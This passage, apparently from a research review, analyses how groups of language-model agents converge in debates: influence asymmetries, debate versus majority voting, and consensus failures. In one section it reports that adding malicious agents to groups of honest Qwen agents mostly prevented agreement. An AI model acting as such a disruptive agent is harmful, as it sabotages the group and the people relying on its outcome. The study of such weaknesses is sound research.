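### Why correct agents break the symmetry

In simple herding models without a bias, swapping the two options changes nothing. A 90 to 10 majority for the wrong answer can therefore last whenever the same majority for the right answer can. For mathematics problems, El and colleagues fitted the pull of contacts that had the right answer separately from the pull of contacts that had a wrong one, and found that the two differed.

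| Model | Friendly contact, right | Friendly contact, wrong | Unfriendly contact, right | Unfriendly contact, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.22 | 2.91 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.30 | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.04 | 1.78 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.12 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

A friendly contact with the right answer pulled 11–17% harder than one with the wrong answer. To see what this does to a group, suppose an agent has n contacts, all friendly. Those with the right answer pull with strength r and the others with strength w. If m is the group opinion, counted in favour of the right answer, the log-odds that the agent answers correctly are

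n[r(1 + m) − w(1 − m)]/2 = 2β(m + h),

where β = n(r + w)/4 and h = (r − w)/(r + w).

The difference in pull therefore acts exactly like a bias h towards the right answer. For the four models, h is small, between 0.05 and 0.08, but it lowers the share of agents that must start with the right answer for it to win. In a large, well-mixed group with β = 2, that share falls from 50% to about 42–45%.

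Below that share, a wrong majority still takes over. According to the boundary derived earlier for revising groups, a bias of 0.08 prevents lasting wrong majorities only if β is below about 1.3. Better arguments with this much effect would help a divided group much more than one that has already settled on the wrong answer.

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) looks for such a critical starting share and predicts it from measurements on single agents. Groups crossed the predicted transition points with one of the three models tested, but with another they followed the assertion they were given instead of the truth.

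El and colleagues suggest that communities find the truth because agents with the right answer have more influence, but agents could also lean towards the right answer by themselves. In the formula, a difference in influence and a bias have the same effect on an agent with a given number of contacts. If agents with evenly split contacts picked the right answer about 60% of the time for any reason, the fit would look much the same. The fitted leaning g would hardly reflect such a bias, because the right answer appeared in either position at random. Letting agents answer again without any messages would show how much of the improvement comes from their peers.

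### A debate with no pull towards the truth

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that debate alone does not change how often agents are right on average. In their model, an agent's belief works like a box of votes. If the box holds ten votes and six are for the right answer, the agent gives the right answer with probability 60%. After each round, the agent adds the answers it has seen, including its own, to the box.

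When five agents all start with a 60% belief in the right answer, three of their five answers are right on average. The box then holds 15 votes, nine of them for the right answer, so the belief is still 60%. In a single debate, five right answers would raise the belief to 73% and five wrong answers would lower it to 40%, but these changes cancel out over many debates. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

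This is the same as copying in proportion, which produced no lasting wrong majority in the line of voters. A lead neither grows nor shrinks on average, so there is no critical point. The group doesn't tend towards the truth either, because right and wrong answers each add one vote to the box.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees. This holds if all agents start with the same belief and see everyone's answers. It can fail if they are arranged in a ring and see only their neighbours, or if they start with different beliefs. The updating rule also assumes that the reason given with an answer makes no difference. The proof therefore explains what happens when agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, but it can't show that agents behave this way.

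Choi and colleagues also ran debates among five agents on seven sets of questions. The table compares the average accuracy of a single agent, a vote on the first answers, and a vote after a debate in which every agent saw all the responses.

| Model | Single agent | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
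| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Debate never beat the simple vote on average. For Qwen, the gap after two rounds comes entirely from the arithmetic questions. Without them, the vote and the two-round debate both score 73%.

Individual agents' accuracy stayed nearly flat across rounds on most of the tests, as the model predicts, but on formal logic, accuracy among Qwen agents fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth. The figures also appear to start after the first exchange of answers, which would leave out the step where peers might matter most. On arithmetic, Qwen agents were right 54% of the time in the first round, compared with 81% for a single agent. Part of that drop could come from replies the program failed to read. Choi and colleagues found that, on one set of mathematics problems, changing how the program extracted answers reversed the ranking of debate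 and voting.

Agents can herd without changing their average accuracy. Suppose 70% of agents are right on each of half the questions and 30% on each of the rest. If they all follow the majority, accuracy rises to 100% on the first half and falls to zero on the second, but the average stays at 50%. A majority vote would have the same winner before and after the debate. Measuring how agreement changes on each question would distinguish herding from the model of Choi and colleagues, in which a 70 to 30 split does not grow on average.

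Choi and colleagues also tried to steer agents towards correct answers. When the program kept every right answer that an agent gave, average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%. This is little evidence about whether exchanging arguments helps, because an agent guessing among four options would find the right one within five tries 76% of the time. In more practical versions, agents either kept answers that matched the majority or sometimes adopted the majority's answer. These versions reached 75–76% accuracy after five rounds, better than ordinary debate but no better than voting.

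### Why one discussion beat the vote and another did not

The first majority in each community of El and colleagues is a vote without discussion, so their agents did improve on voting. This is probably because they gave their first answers without working through the problem first, and their messages may have contained the first real reasoning about it. The agents in *Debate or Vote* could reason before their first answer, so their peers had less to add.

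The choice of questions may also have helped. El and colleagues used problems on which agents were divided, where a small advantage for the right answer can decide the outcome. Their agents had also studied different worked examples, while Choi and colleagues mostly used identical agents. Repeating both experiments with equal reasoning time, with and without messages from peers, would show whether discussion helps more than extra thinking time alone.

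### Agents that could not agree on a number

Most groups in the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues failed to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, even though each agent publicly explained every proposal it made in two to four sentences. Larger groups failed more often.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one malicious agent greatly reduced the success rate. The malicious agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to an invalid result. By contrast, the committed agents in the opinion experiments and naming games could move a whole group to their choice, because they all supported the same alternative.

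Several differences could explain why some groups converge and others don't:

| | El and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Berdoz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2 | 2 to 5, or any number | 51 |
| Agents in a group | usually 32 | usually 5 | 4, 8 or 16 |
| Agents see their own last answer | no | yes | yes |
| What the researchers count | side of the majority | answer of the majority | unanimity and a vote to stop |

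Counting only unanimous groups as successes probably explains part of the effect of group size. If each agent independently has a 95% chance of holding the group's preferred number, a group of 4 is unanimous 81% of the time and a group of 16 only 44%. Nearly all of these groups would have a clear majority, which is all the other two experiments measured.

The number of options also matters, because groups choosing among 51 numbers start without a majority to follow. A group of 16 will have, on average, two or three pairs of agents with matching numbers, so several numbers with small leads can compete. Agents that see their own last proposal may also defend it, which the agents in El and colleagues' study could not do.

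Agents that revise at the same time can also swap answers and still disagree, as in the naming game. El and colleagues found that in most settings, agents that never switched sides were the most common kind, followed by those that switched more than twice. Letting agents revise one at a time, as De Marzo and colleagues did, would prevent such swaps.

When the task has few possible answers, agents that exchange reasons can agree more readily than people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares the two on the Wason task, in which a group decides which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents started from the human participants' beliefs. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups reached full consensus, compared with 85.2% of groups using a chat model and 95.6% of groups using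 a reasoning model.
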